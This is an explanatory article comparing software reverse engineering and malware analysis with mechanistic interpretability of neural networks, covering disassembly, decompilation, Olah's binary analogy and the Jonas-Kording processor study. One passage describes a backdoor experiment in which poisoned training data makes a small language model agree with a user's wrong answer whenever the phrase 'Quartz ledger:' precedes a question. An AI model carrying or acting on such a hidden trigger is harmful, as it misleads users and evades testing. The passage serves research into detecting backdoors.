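# Software reverse engineering and malware analysis as models for AI interpretability

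## What are reverse engineering, malware analysis and interpretability?

Software reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code, the text its programmers wrote. Malware analysis applies the same skills to hostile programs such as viruses and spyware. Mechanistic interpretability, a younger field within artificial intelligence (AI) research, studies trained neural networks, which nobody wrote line by line. Its practitioners still say they "reverse engineer" these networks, and some mean it literally.

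### From source code to binary

A compiler translates source code into machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. The file that holds the result is a binary. Troccoli, in *Introduction to Assembly*, a lecture for a Stanford programming course, uses an example small enough to read whole: a function in the language C with the name `sum_array`. It receives a list of whole numbers, `arr`, and the length of that list, `nelems`. It sets a total, `sum`, to zero, and a loop with a counter, `i`, adds the elements one at a time. Then it returns the total. After compiling, the function takes up 28 bytes, which make ten instructions:

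| Bytes | Instruction | Effect, in the words of the source |
|---|---|---|
| b8 00 00 00 00 | `mov $0x0,%eax` | set `i` to 0 |
| ba 00 00 00 00 | `mov $0x0,%edx` | set `sum` to 0 |
| 39 f0 | `cmp %esi,%eax` | compare `i` with `nelems` |
| 7d 0b | `jge 40114f` | if `i` is not smaller, jump ahead to the ninth row |
| 48 63 c8 | `movslq %eax,%rcx` | copy `i` into a wider slot |
| 03 14 8f | `add (%rdi,%rcx,4),%edx` | fetch the number 4 × `i` bytes into `arr` and add it to `sum` |
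| 83 c0 01 | `add $0x1,%eax` | add 1 to `i` |
| eb f1 | `jmp 401140` | go back to the comparison |
| 89 d0 | `mov %edx,%eax` | put `sum` where the caller expects a result |
| c3 | `retq` | return |

The names with a percent sign are registers, which are small, very fast storage slots inside the processor. The explanations in the right-hand column are not in the binary. The processor doesn't need the names `arr`, `nelems`, `sum` and `i`, so the compiler replaces them with registers. The registers don't match the names one to one, because `%eax` holds the counter during the loop and the total at the end. An analyst who assumed that `%eax` always holds the counter would misread the ninth row.

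Compiling also removes every actual type from the program, as Brown University's *Lecture 10* explains. A trace sometimes remains. The 4 in the sixth row, for example, shows that the elements sit four bytes apart, but nobody can tell from the bytes whether they are prices or temperatures. Comments are gone too. The loop has become one comparison and two jumps, and writing it in another style could have produced the same ten instructions. *SoK* (2026), a review of attempts to recover source code with language models, therefore treats compiling as many-to-one. Different sources can produce the same binary, so the binary alone is not enough to identify the original. Larger programs usually lose more because compilers rearrange code for speed. For instance, they copy a small function into the places that use it, after which it may no longer exist separately.

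The name `sum_array` survived because the file kept its symbol table, a list of the names and addresses of functions and global variables. Software makers commonly delete this table before release, which is called stripping. *SK2Decompile* (2025) shows an example from database code. Before stripping, an analyst sees function names like `deadlock_search` and `change_victim`. Afterwards, the analyst sees placeholders like `sub_FFB80`, which a tool has derived from memory addresses.

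### Reading a binary, and running it

Disassembly translates a binary's bytes into the processor instructions they stand for, such as `83 c0 01` into `add $0x1,%eax`. Decompilation goes further and rebuilds something that resembles source code. *Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a C function, `createDimensions`, that splits a number into two factors. The free decompiler Ghidra turns the compiled version into code that behaves correctly, but it names the function `FUN_00101140`, its inputs `param_1` and `param_2`, and one of its variables `iVar1`. LLM4Decompile, a decompiler built on a language model, produces code that is much easier to read but incorrect. It leaves out the check that the two factors multiply to the original number, so for 11 it would return 3 and 3.

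Disassembly and decompilation are both forms of static analysis, which means studying a program without running it. *FDM* (2026), a framework for building malware detectors, lists other material that static analysis can extract from a file, including stretches of text and the outside functions that the program calls. An analyst might look more closely at a calculator program that imports functions for sending data over a network, for example. Dynamic analysis means running the program and recording what it does, such as which files it opens and which computers it contacts. *What Malware Actually Does* (2026) argues for dynamic analysis because it lets analysts observe behaviour directly, whereas static analysis only lets them infer it. However, a run shows only what the program did on that occasion, which may not be everything it can do.

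Malware is software written to harm or misuse the system it runs on, such as a worm that copies itself from machine to machine. The US standards agency NIST collects a long list of definitions, many of which refer to the program's purpose, such as compromising data or doing something unauthorised. Purpose is hard to identify in a binary because a backup tool and ransomware may both encrypt every file on a disk.

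Malware analysts also use signatures and sandboxes. A signature is a pattern that can be used to recognise known code. NIST's *signature* entry gives the example of a string of bytes in a virus. A scanner that has this string on its list can flag new copies of the virus without anyone analysing them. A sandbox is an isolated environment for running suspicious software, which NIST's *Sandbox* entry describes as a "restricted, controlled execution environment". The system in *What Malware Actually Does* uses a sandbox called CAPE, which runs Windows programs in a virtual machine and logs their processes, file changes and network traffic. The paper's dataset contains 8,047 samples, which include harmless programs and malware from 37 families.

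### What a trained network contains

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Its basic unit, a neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number of its own, adds up the products and passes the result through a simple fixed function. For three inputs that is

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

where f might be the rule "replace anything negative with zero". (Most neurons also add a constant.) The numbers w are the weights, or parameters. If all three weights are 1 and the inputs are positive, this neuron does for a list of three what `sum_array` does.

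A training program can set those weights automatically. It gives the network examples, here lists with their correct totals, measures the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The weights would move towards 1 and might stop at 0.998, 1.001 and 1.000. Training produces only those three numbers, with no label saying that they perform addition.

An observer can guess how a network with three weights works, but the largest language models already had hundreds of billions of weights in 2022. That year, Olah set out the parallel with compiled software in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The weights, which stay fixed after training, correspond to the program's binary. The activations, which are the intermediate values (like *a* above) that the network computes anew for each input, correspond to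 the contents of the program's memory while it runs.

The addition example is also a little misleading, because a network may not find the method a person would use. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person would add and then wrap around, but the network had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which represent data as sums of waves. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. Sharkey and colleagues write that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

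Interpretability researchers mostly look for features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Olah gives the example of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves or to cars. More generally, he describes a feature as a direction among the activations, meaning a weighted mixture of them, which need not correspond to any single neuron. He says a satisfying definition is hard to find, since "a property that people can put into words" would exclude any feature that people do not understand. Many neurons respond to several kinds of thing, partly because a network can represent more features than it has neurons (superposition). A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, units that respond to wheels and to windows might feed a unit that responds to cars.

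Some researchers also look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea to Geigel, who in 2013 embedded a malicious payload in a network's weights and activated it with a specific sequence. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) builds a simple modern case. A small language model is trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker alters a fraction of the training examples, putting the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changing the target so that the model agrees with the user. If a user asks the finished model for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, it still answers Lima, unless the phrase comes before the question, in which case it answers Quito. Accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 0.88,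 so anyone testing the model would have to guess the phrase to find it. Other triggers are even harder to guess. *You Are the Trigger* cites attacks triggered by a set of fragments scattered over a conversation, or by training the model further.

### One question and three aims

A reverse engineer with a stripped binary and a researcher with a file of weights are in a similar position. Each has the complete artefact and can run it as often as they like, but can't readily see how it works. Sharkey and colleagues describe one procedure for studying both, and engines too: take the thing apart, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, then test the hypotheses. Security analysts have had decades of practice at this. Can interpretability researchers learn from them, and perhaps the other way round?

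That depends on what the analyst is after. The most ambitious aim is full reconstruction, an account of the whole artefact that a person could read in its place. For `sum_array` this takes an afternoon. For programs in general, *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) holds that decompilers build a higher-level version from whatever information remains and try to preserve the program's behaviour, but do not recover the unique original source. Shypula and colleagues point out that checking whether two programs behave the same is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle it for every pair, so they compare the programs on test cases. A network has no lost original to recover. The nearest equivalent to full reconstruction is probably the demanding half of the definition of understanding that Sharkey and colleagues adopt, which is knowing the mechanisms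 well enough to predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs. The other half requires only that the knowledge help to reach some practical goal.

Much useful work has the narrower aim of answering one specific question. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) is a first-hand account by the analyst Marcus Hutchins of the day the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world, encrypting files and demanding payment. Hutchins ran a sample in an isolated environment and saw it look up an unregistered internet domain. He registered the domain, as he routinely did to track infections. An employee then concluded from the code that the registration had set off the encryption, while Darien Huss, a researcher at the security firm Proofpoint, concluded that it had stopped the malware. Hutchins ran the sample again and nothing happened. When he changed a setting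 on the test machine so that the connection to the domain would fail, the sample encrypted his files. He then read the code himself to confirm that it tries to reach the domain and exits if it succeeds, but the two runs had already shown that Huss was right, without requiring Hutchins to understand the rest of the program.

The third aim is assurance, which means justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in use. For a suspicious file or a new model, this includes confidence that nothing harmful is present. The analyst has to rule out harmful behaviour on every input, and testing alone rarely does that. `sum_array` has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs for two-element lists alone, and testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 500 years. But reading its ten instructions shows that its only conditional jump depends solely on the counter and the length, so no special list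 can trigger different behaviour. This is roughly why Olah thinks reading is worthwhile. Code describes a program's behaviour over an enormous space of inputs without being enormous itself, and weights are also a finite description, if people can learn to understand them.

An analyst can answer a specific question correctly and still make almost no progress on this third aim. Hutchins knew exactly why the sample had stopped, but in the same MalwareTech post he warned that the attackers could remove the domain check and try again. He advised readers to patch their systems as quickly as possible.

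## Who compares trained networks to compiled programs, and why not to brains?

The comparison with compiled programs comes mainly from Chris Olah, who had started with a comparison to biology. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) called the study of circuits a kind of "cellular biology of deep learning". It proposed studying a network empirically, perhaps as one would an organism, and requiring claims about it to be falsifiable. For example, someone who claims to understand a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights.

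They also borrowed methods from neuroscience. They gave seven arguments that certain neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 detect curves, several of which used classic techniques for studying vision in animals. They found the photographs that most excited a neuron, tested it with artificial curves at various angles, and rotated images to see one neuron stop responding as the next in its family started. The seventh argument was closer to software engineering. They set all the weights of a small circuit by hand, following their own account of how curve detection works, and the result behaved much like the original. They called this a "cleanroom reimplementation", programmers' term for rewriting a program from a description of what it does, without copying its code.

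### The binary beside the brain

The comparison with binaries appears a year later in the same series. In the first sentence of *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) write that understanding a network is "a little bit like reverse engineering a large compiled binary", with the weights as the compiled instructions. Their second paragraph discusses the many neuroscientists who are trying to map connectomes, which show which neurons connect to which. Such a map reveals which weights are not zero, but not whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how strongly. People who study artificial networks already have all of that information, and Voss and colleagues are surprised by how seldom they look at it.

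Voss and colleagues use the comparison with binaries to explain feature visualisations, which are pictures that a program generates by adjusting an image until a chosen neuron responds strongly. A person reading compiled code names the values in the registers to keep track of them, and Voss and colleagues describe the pictures as automatic variable names for neurons. A weight between two neurons begins to make sense once a reader can see, for example, that one neuron's picture shows a wheel and the other's shows a car.

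Reading weights can still mislead. Some neurons in InceptionV1 detect boundaries by responding to fine texture next to coarse texture, in either order. Fine texture in a given place therefore excites such a neuron in one arrangement and inhibits it in the other. When Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights of several layers together to simplify the picture, the two effects cancelled out, so the fine-texture neurons appeared to have no influence.

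Voss is listed first on the article, but according to its contribution note, Olah wrote it and Voss adapted it for publication, edited some of the text and improved the diagrams. The article and Olah's 2022 essay therefore present one person's idea at two stages, and are not independent endorsements of it.

### Olah's argument for reading the weights

In the 2022 essay, Olah calls the analogy "quite deep" and lists five parallels. The right-hand column below adds examples from the function `sum_array` and the three-weight neuron that does the same job:

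| Computer programs | Neural networks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability | working out that each of them adds up a list |
| Program binary | Network parameters | the 28 bytes; the weights 0.998, 1.001 and 1.000 |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture | the processor; the rule "multiply, add up, apply f" |
| Program state or memory | Layer representation or activations | the contents of the registers; the value *a* |
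| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction | the running total; a neuron that holds the sum |

His argument starts from the number of possible inputs. A picture of 20 by 20 pixels, each either black or white, can take 2⁴⁰⁰ forms, or about 10¹²⁰, and every additional pixel doubles the number. Real inputs are far larger. Nobody can understand a function over such a space by trying inputs, because the work grows exponentially. Researchers call this the curse of dimensionality, though they usually worry about it because a network has to learn from comparatively few examples.

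Olah considers several ways to avoid the problem. Researchers can study toy networks with very few inputs, or how a large network behaves close to one input. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a decision, do roughly the latter. Researchers could also ignore unrealistic inputs, since most random arrangements of pixels don't look like anything. Olah says he was once quite invested in this idea, but he objects that realistic images also vary in a great many ways, because almost any object could enter a given photograph from any side.

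Programmers who reverse engineer software also face too many possible inputs to try, but they can understand a program by reading its code. A network's parameters are likewise a finite description of what it does on every input, so Olah concludes that we should try to understand networks through their parameters.

A parameter has no meaning by itself. The statement `y = x + 5` is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what `x` and `y` are, and the weight 0.998 is part of an addition only if its input is an item on a list. Each parameter describes how some activations affect later ones, so a researcher has to understand the activations at both ends. A layer may have thousands of activations, which brings back the curse of dimensionality. Reverse engineers get around this in ordinary software by dividing memory into variables and working out what each one represents. (The division is not always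 obvious, as the double use of `%eax` in `sum_array` shows.) Olah thinks that activations must also be divided, into features that people can understand independently, so he regards the search for interpretable features as arguably the central task of the field.

He even ranks it above modularity, the division of a program into separate functions. He says a program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, but a program whose memory has no coherent variables "seems terrifying".

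Computer hardware makes it convenient for programmers to keep variables coherent. Processors have instructions that work on whole bytes, so programmers usually let a byte stand for one thing and rarely use its eight bits for eight unrelated things. Olah sees a similar pressure in networks. The activation function f acts on each neuron's value separately, which often makes it useful for a feature to have its own neuron. This is only a tendency, though, and one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which can't be considered individually.

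The argument therefore shows what researchers need, but not that they can get it, because a finite description may still be one that nobody can read. As evidence that people could read it, Olah says that they can often understand compiled operating systems eventually, but he doesn't name a case. He expects interpretability to be at least as difficult as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, with no standard recipe and no short explanation of the result.

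It is also an argument about understanding the whole network. An analyst with a narrower question may need very few variables. To explain why the WannaCry ransomware stopped, Marcus Hutchins needed only one variable, which was whether a certain internet domain responded.

### A research programme from a conversation

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda seems to have been surprised by how common such narrow questions are. In 2022 he talked to Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware, and published his notes as *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Nanda had thought reverse engineers aimed to turn a whole program back into source code. Yona told him that they rarely do and that it would be a massive waste of time, since they mostly want to find and understand the part of a program that matters to them.

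From this, Nanda drew up a possible programme for interpretability with five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour to explain.
2. Train a toy model to do it, as simple as possible but still a good simulation of the real model.
3. Study how the toy model does it.
4. Extract the core patterns, or fingerprints, of the behaviour.
5. Scan the real network for these fingerprints.

Suppose researchers want to know how a large language model closes brackets correctly when it writes code. They could train a tiny network only on strings of brackets. If they found that it keeps a running count of open brackets, they could describe how this count appears in the weights and activations, then search the large model for something similar. This search resembles a virus scanner's search for signatures, except that the scanner looks for code already found in real viruses, while Nanda's fingerprint comes from the tiny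 network instead of the large model.

That difference could be a problem. The large model might copy patterns from nearby lines instead of counting brackets, in which case the scan would find nothing. Or it might contain a counter that it uses for something else, such as indentation. Nanda describes the result of a scan as "non-rigorous" evidence, which seems right. A match is a reason to look more closely at one part of the network, but researchers can conclude little from a scan without one, because they don't know how many other ways there are to do the task.

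The programme also depends on networks resembling one another. Olah and colleagues had proposed in 2020 that similar features and circuits form in different models, which they called the universality hypothesis. They had found curve detectors in four well-known image networks, including AlexNet and InceptionV1, but called their evidence anecdotal. To explain why universality matters, they drew another comparison from biology, asking whether it would still make sense to study cells in general if every species had cells with completely different parts. The same question applies to studying a toy model in place of a large one.

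Nanda also noted a "big disanalogy". Software usually represents its input in a standard form that is easy to recognise. An image program, for instance, will store a height and a width. In a network, finding the representations takes a lot of effort. The analogy is therefore weakest at the step Olah's argument depends on.

In the notes, Nanda lists neuroscience and systems biology alongside software reverse engineering as fields that might offer useful insights, so he isn't arguing against biology. He also admits to being biased, because he already thought of interpretability as similar to reverse engineering before the call. The call gave him what he calls external validation from one expert.

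### Brain science on a games console

People often cite Jonas and Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) as evidence against borrowing from brain science. The two researchers, who have a background in neuroscience, wanted to test the standard methods of their field. This is difficult to do on a brain because nobody knows the right answer, so they chose a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. It powered the Apple I and the Commodore 64 and is virtually identical to the chip in the Atari games console.

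Another team, Visual6502, had already reverse engineered the chip. They removed its casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) connect. Their simulation of this wiring was exact enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording used three of them, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the "behaviours" of their artificial animal.

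Jonas and Kording also described a good answer in advance. They hoped the methods of neuroscience would lead towards the hierarchy that electrical engineering students learn. In this hierarchy, the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves data between registers or sends it to a unit that does arithmetic. This unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

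One of these methods is the lesion study, in which researchers damage part of a brain to see which abilities disappear. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, any one of another 200 stopped two, and any one of another 186 stopped only one. The remaining 1,565 made no difference. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) The 186 carry out simple functions such as addition, which only one game happened to need at that stage, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

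Another method is to measure tuning, meaning how a single cell's activity varies with something in the outside world. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose switching depended strongly on the brightness of the pixel the console had just displayed. They knew that none of the five they plotted was directly related to that brightness. The apparent tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

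They averaged the activity of whole regions of the chip, as brain scans do, and found rhythms much like those of real brains. These were by-products of the computation and revealed little about it. They also used Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one region's past activity helps predict another's activity, and recovered some true connections, such as the decoder's effect on the status bits. But for *Pitfall*, the test missed the obvious influence of the accumulator (the register that collects results) on the other registers. Finally, they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns over time and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both findings were correct, but neither explained how the chip processes information.

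Jonas and Kording concluded that more data would not be enough, since they already had complete data on the chip. They concluded that neuroscientists would not understand the chip with their current approaches, but did not rule out that other approaches could work.

### What critics replied, and what the chip leaves open

Some neuroscientists agreed. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* quotes Anthony Zador, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who thought the paper put into words what most thoughtful people in the field believed but had not said. *Neuroscience needs behavior*, which argues for more careful study of behaviour, calls the paper a "sobering result". But Terrence Sejnowski, of the Salk Institute, told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading", because brains and processors differ in a huge number of ways. Stanford University's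 *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises a related doubt. A chip has modules in a hierarchy, but nobody knows whether a brain does, so the kind of answer that satisfies an electrical engineer may not exist for the brain.

Jonas and Kording anticipated this objection. They accept that the brain evolved and has noisy cells and enormous parallelism, while a small team designed the chip over a few years. But they think many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, so they see little reason to trust a method on the brain if it fails on the chip.

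A trained network resembles both the chip and the brain in ways that matter for interpretability. Researchers have the same access to it as to the chip, since they can record every value, repeat a run exactly and change any part. But its origin is more like the brain's, because no team designed its internal parts. Jonas and Kording mention artificial networks as systems that remain hard to understand even though people build them. They suggest that the brain might be hard to understand for the same reason, if it learns in a similar way.

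In Olah's table, the processor corresponds to a network's architecture, which interpretability researchers already know, and the program corresponds to its weights. The programs in this experiment were the three games, whose code Jonas and Kording never analysed. There is no reason to expect a general-purpose processor to contain a part for *Donkey Kong*, but a network's weights hold what it has learned, so a component for one particular task is at least possible. The lesion result is a good warning against naming a part after whatever breaks when it is removed, but it doesn't show that removing parts of a network is always uninformative. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would have meant far more if they could have controlled the exact code the processor was running at the time.

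Tests on real networks give a more direct reason for caution. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, describes several difficulties. Researchers can trace a function to one part of a network and then produce the same change in behaviour by editing weights elsewhere. Simplified summaries of a network's activity can fit the training data but fail on new data. In the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons. These difficulties come from the networks themselves, so an analyst trained on malware would face them too.

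The experiment also did not test a rival method, since Jonas and Kording did not give the same chip to reverse engineers who had never heard of adders and registers. The Visual6502 team recovered the wiring, but people knew what the modules were for because other people had designed them. The strongest support for the reverse engineers is probably Jonas and Kording's remark, near the end of the paper, that they could have searched for adders if they had known that a processor contains them. Nanda's fifth step is a search of this kind.

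The comparison between networks and binaries is well documented in work by Olah, Voss, Nanda and others. The stronger claim, that malware analysis should replace natural science as the model for interpretability, largely combines ideas from these works, but none of the works described here makes it. Olah writes about reverse engineering in general and does not single out malware. Nanda wants to learn from several fields at once. Jonas says in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that the chip study aimed to highlight deficiencies in understanding that arise when people apply current techniques to large datasets. He is criticizing certain techniques, not natural science.

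### The case for treating AI models as complex systems

Other critics think interpretability needs more natural science, but at a higher level. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott describe AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weakly connected components interact to produce behaviour that a few components alone would not show. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore want researchers to begin with large-scale patterns of activity across many neurons. They recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. This method finds such patterns and then strengthens or suppresses them, for example to make a model more honest.

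Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but people want an explanation short enough to hold in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, it should have been possible to build a far smaller model. A short explanation will therefore leave things out, and they expect it to omit the unusual cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and which are often the ones in which a system becomes dangerous.

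This is a convincing objection to one-paragraph explanations, but Olah had not promised any. Engineers can find out how a particular part of an operating system works even though the whole system can't be explained in a paragraph. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Although it matters little to someone with one specific question, it matters a great deal to anyone who wants assurance, because a summary that is right about 99 percent of a model's behaviour could still omit a backdoor.

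Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that individual parts tell researchers little, because models often keep most of their overall behaviour even when entire layers are missing. But a system can tolerate some damage and still have parts with clear functions, as the chip does. When Jonas and Kording disabled its transistors one at a time, nearly 45 percent of these single failures left all three games able to start, yet engineers can explain the chip part by part. Losing one transistor is much milder damage than losing a layer, however, and a longer test would presumably have caught more of the failures.

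Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record as evidence, calling the returns from interpretability so far "roughly nonexistent". In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components that seemed to be involved in one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components performed worse, so they could not have been the whole explanation. In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in the language model BERT and found a compelling pattern, but it vanished on a different set of sentences. These two examples support a more modest conclusion, that researchers' accounts of components held for the inputs they had tried and then failed on others.

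### Is interpretability a natural science?

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) considers what kind of science interpretability is. A natural science such as biology explains physical things through hypotheses and experiments, while a formal science such as algebra derives conclusions about abstract structures from axioms. The paper concludes that interpretability is a natural science with artificial and formal objects, and calls it "The Strange Science". The objects are neural networks, which people make and which are abstract structures, fixed functions from inputs to outputs. Yet interpretability researchers rarely try to prove theorems about networks. They observe, guess and test, because knowing every number in a network doesn't tell them how it works. Unlike physicists, who use mathematics to describe what they have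 observed, they already have the mathematics and use observation to understand it.

On this account, nobody needs to choose between the reverse engineer and the biologist, because both form hypotheses about an object they did not design and then try to refute them. The standard for a good explanation matters more, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a demanding one. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps also match the network's. For example, "it adds the numbers and wraps around" would predict every answer from the network that learned clock arithmetic using waves, but would wrongly describe how the network computes those answers.

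They add that how closely the steps have to match depends on the purpose. A rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, but a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a much more precise one. Some questions can't be settled by explaining the network alone, because people mostly deal with larger systems that combine a network with tools, search procedures or other networks, and the behaviour of the whole may not be apparent from the network.

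All of this assumes that people can understand what they find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the concepts a machine uses from those humans understand. Some of the machine's concepts will be unfamiliar at first, but people could learn them. Others, which they call alien concepts, might be impossible to translate, however good the explanation. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts don't matter much. In its strong form, it states that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and in its weak form, most of it. They leave defining that class to future work.

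They argue only that interpretability cannot succeed without the principle, not that the principle is true. Some examples are encouraging, but they are a biased sample, because a concept that nobody could understand would not appear in the literature as a discovery. Olah and colleagues did not expect to find neurons that compare fine and coarse texture, but found these neurons simple once they understood them. Researchers also eventually made sense of the clock-arithmetic network.

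Reverse engineers are optimists too. Yona told Nanda that if a computer can process a piece of code, a person should be able to understand it. That is reasonable for most software, because someone understood at least part of it well enough to write it, but nobody has ever understood a network's weights in that way.

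## How does a decompiler recover readable code from a binary?

Some of this optimism is justified because reverse engineers usually start from the output of a decompiler, which does a compiler's job in reverse, rather than from raw machine code. Abusabha and Hwang (2026), in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, trace the usual design to the 1990s, when Cifuentes and colleagues organised a decompiler into stages, like a compiler. The commercial decompiler Hex-Rays and the free Ghidra still work in stages, although the stages depend on one another more than a simple sequence would suggest.

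A short function is enough to show most of them. It copies bytes from one place in memory to another and stops once it has copied a zero. Programs in C mark the end of a piece of text with a zero byte, so this is a way of copying text, which programmers call a string. On the same kind of processor as `sum_array`, the function might take up 18 bytes:

| Address | Bytes | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
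| 401150 | 0f b6 06 | `movzbl (%rsi),%eax` | fetch the byte at the address in `%rsi` |
| 401153 | 88 07 | `mov %al,(%rdi)` | store it at the address in `%rdi` |
| 401155 | 48 83 c6 01 | `add $0x1,%rsi` | move the first address on by one |
| 401159 | 48 83 c7 01 | `add $0x1,%rdi` | move the second address on by one |
| 40115d | 84 c0 | `test %al,%al` | check whether the byte was zero |
| 40115f | 75 ef | `jne 401150` | if it wasn't, go back to the start |
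| 401161 | c3 | `retq` | return |

(`%al` is the lowest byte of `%eax`.)

### Finding the instructions

A decompiler starts with only the bytes in the second column, which sit among thousands of others in the file. Many of those others are not instructions. A binary also contains text, tables of addresses and padding, sometimes in the middle of the code, and nothing marks where they begin. The byte `75` starts a jump in this function, but in text it would be the letter "u". A disassembler can also make errors by starting at the wrong byte. If it began one byte late here, it would translate `b6 06` as an instruction to put the number 6 into a register called `%dh`. That instruction is valid, so the tool would not report a problem.

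Disassemblers use two main methods. A linear sweep goes straight through the code, starting each instruction where the last one ended. Recursive descent starts at an address known to hold code and follows the jumps and calls from there. In the example, it would reach `75 ef` and continue at both 401150 and 401161. This method avoids decoding most data as instructions, but it can't follow jumps whose destinations the program calculates, which compiled programs often use to choose between many cases.

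No tool can work out all of these destinations. A program could jump to certain bytes only after a calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide for every calculation whether it will finish. Separating code from data is therefore undecidable in general.

In practice, disassembly results range from nearly perfect to poor. Pang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *SoK: All You Ever Wanted to Know About x86/x64 Binary Disassembly*, tested nine open-source tools and two commercial ones on 3,788 binaries. To check the tools' output, they modified compilers to record where the real instructions were. Strict recursive descent missed 49 percent of the code on average. Most tools therefore add guesswork, such as searching the gaps it leaves for byte patterns that often begin a function. The table shows four tools' results on Linux programs at a common optimisation setting. Precision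 is the share of reported instructions that were real, and recall is the share of real instructions the tool found.

| Tool | Average precision | Worst precision | Average recall | Worst recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objdump (linear sweep) | 99.94% | 84.76% | 99.94% | 99.56% |
| IDA Pro (commercial) | 99.99% | 99.76% | 99.95% | 98.15% |
| Ghidra | 99.99% | 99.68% | 94.90% | 51.31% |
| BAP | 99.98% | 99.70% | 66.88% | 9.81% |

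Objdump did worst on the encryption library OpenSSL, which has a lot of data mixed in with hand-written instructions. Ghidra did as well as it did partly because it used records that compilers leave in Linux files for handling errors, which also reveal where functions start. Without them, its average recall fell to 80.65 percent. Finding functions was harder than finding instructions, and the recursive tools missed a quarter of all functions on average.

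The tools in this test date from 2014 to 2020, and nobody had deliberately disguised the programs. Malware authors often disguise theirs, and analysts rarely have a correct answer to check the output against. *Ghidra: Is Newer Always Better?* (Crussell, 2025) instead looked for changes in the output across 30 versions of Ghidra, using 3,751 files from a malware collection. For one sample, every version gave the same result. For another, the output changed at five releases, partly because the developers had corrected how Ghidra decoded certain instructions. A third sample made Ghidra crash from version 10.0.3 until a fix in version 10.2, although earlier versions had processed it. Two analysts who open the same file in different versions of Ghidra may therefore start with different output.

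### From instructions to variables

The decompiler next builds a control-flow graph. It groups the instructions into blocks that always run from beginning to end, and connects the blocks with arrows for the possible jumps. The string example has two blocks. The first contains the first six instructions and has one arrow back to itself and another to the second block, which only returns.

Then it translates the instructions into an intermediate language, which Ghidra calls P-code and Hex-Rays calls microcode. The later stages can then work in much the same way for different processors. The translation also spells out effects that the instructions leave implicit. For example, `test` doesn't jump anywhere. It sets several one-bit flags, one of which `jne` then checks. A simplified translation of the first block looks like this:

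```
t = byte at rsi
byte at rdi = t
rsi = rsi + 1
rdi = rdi + 1
zero = (t == 0)
if not zero, go to start
```

Data-flow analysis follows each value from the place that sets it to the places that use it. The program uses `zero` only once, so the decompiler can merge the last two lines into "if t is not 0, go to start". It can also delete any value the program never uses. For instance, both `add` instructions set flags, but `test` overwrites them before any other instruction checks them.

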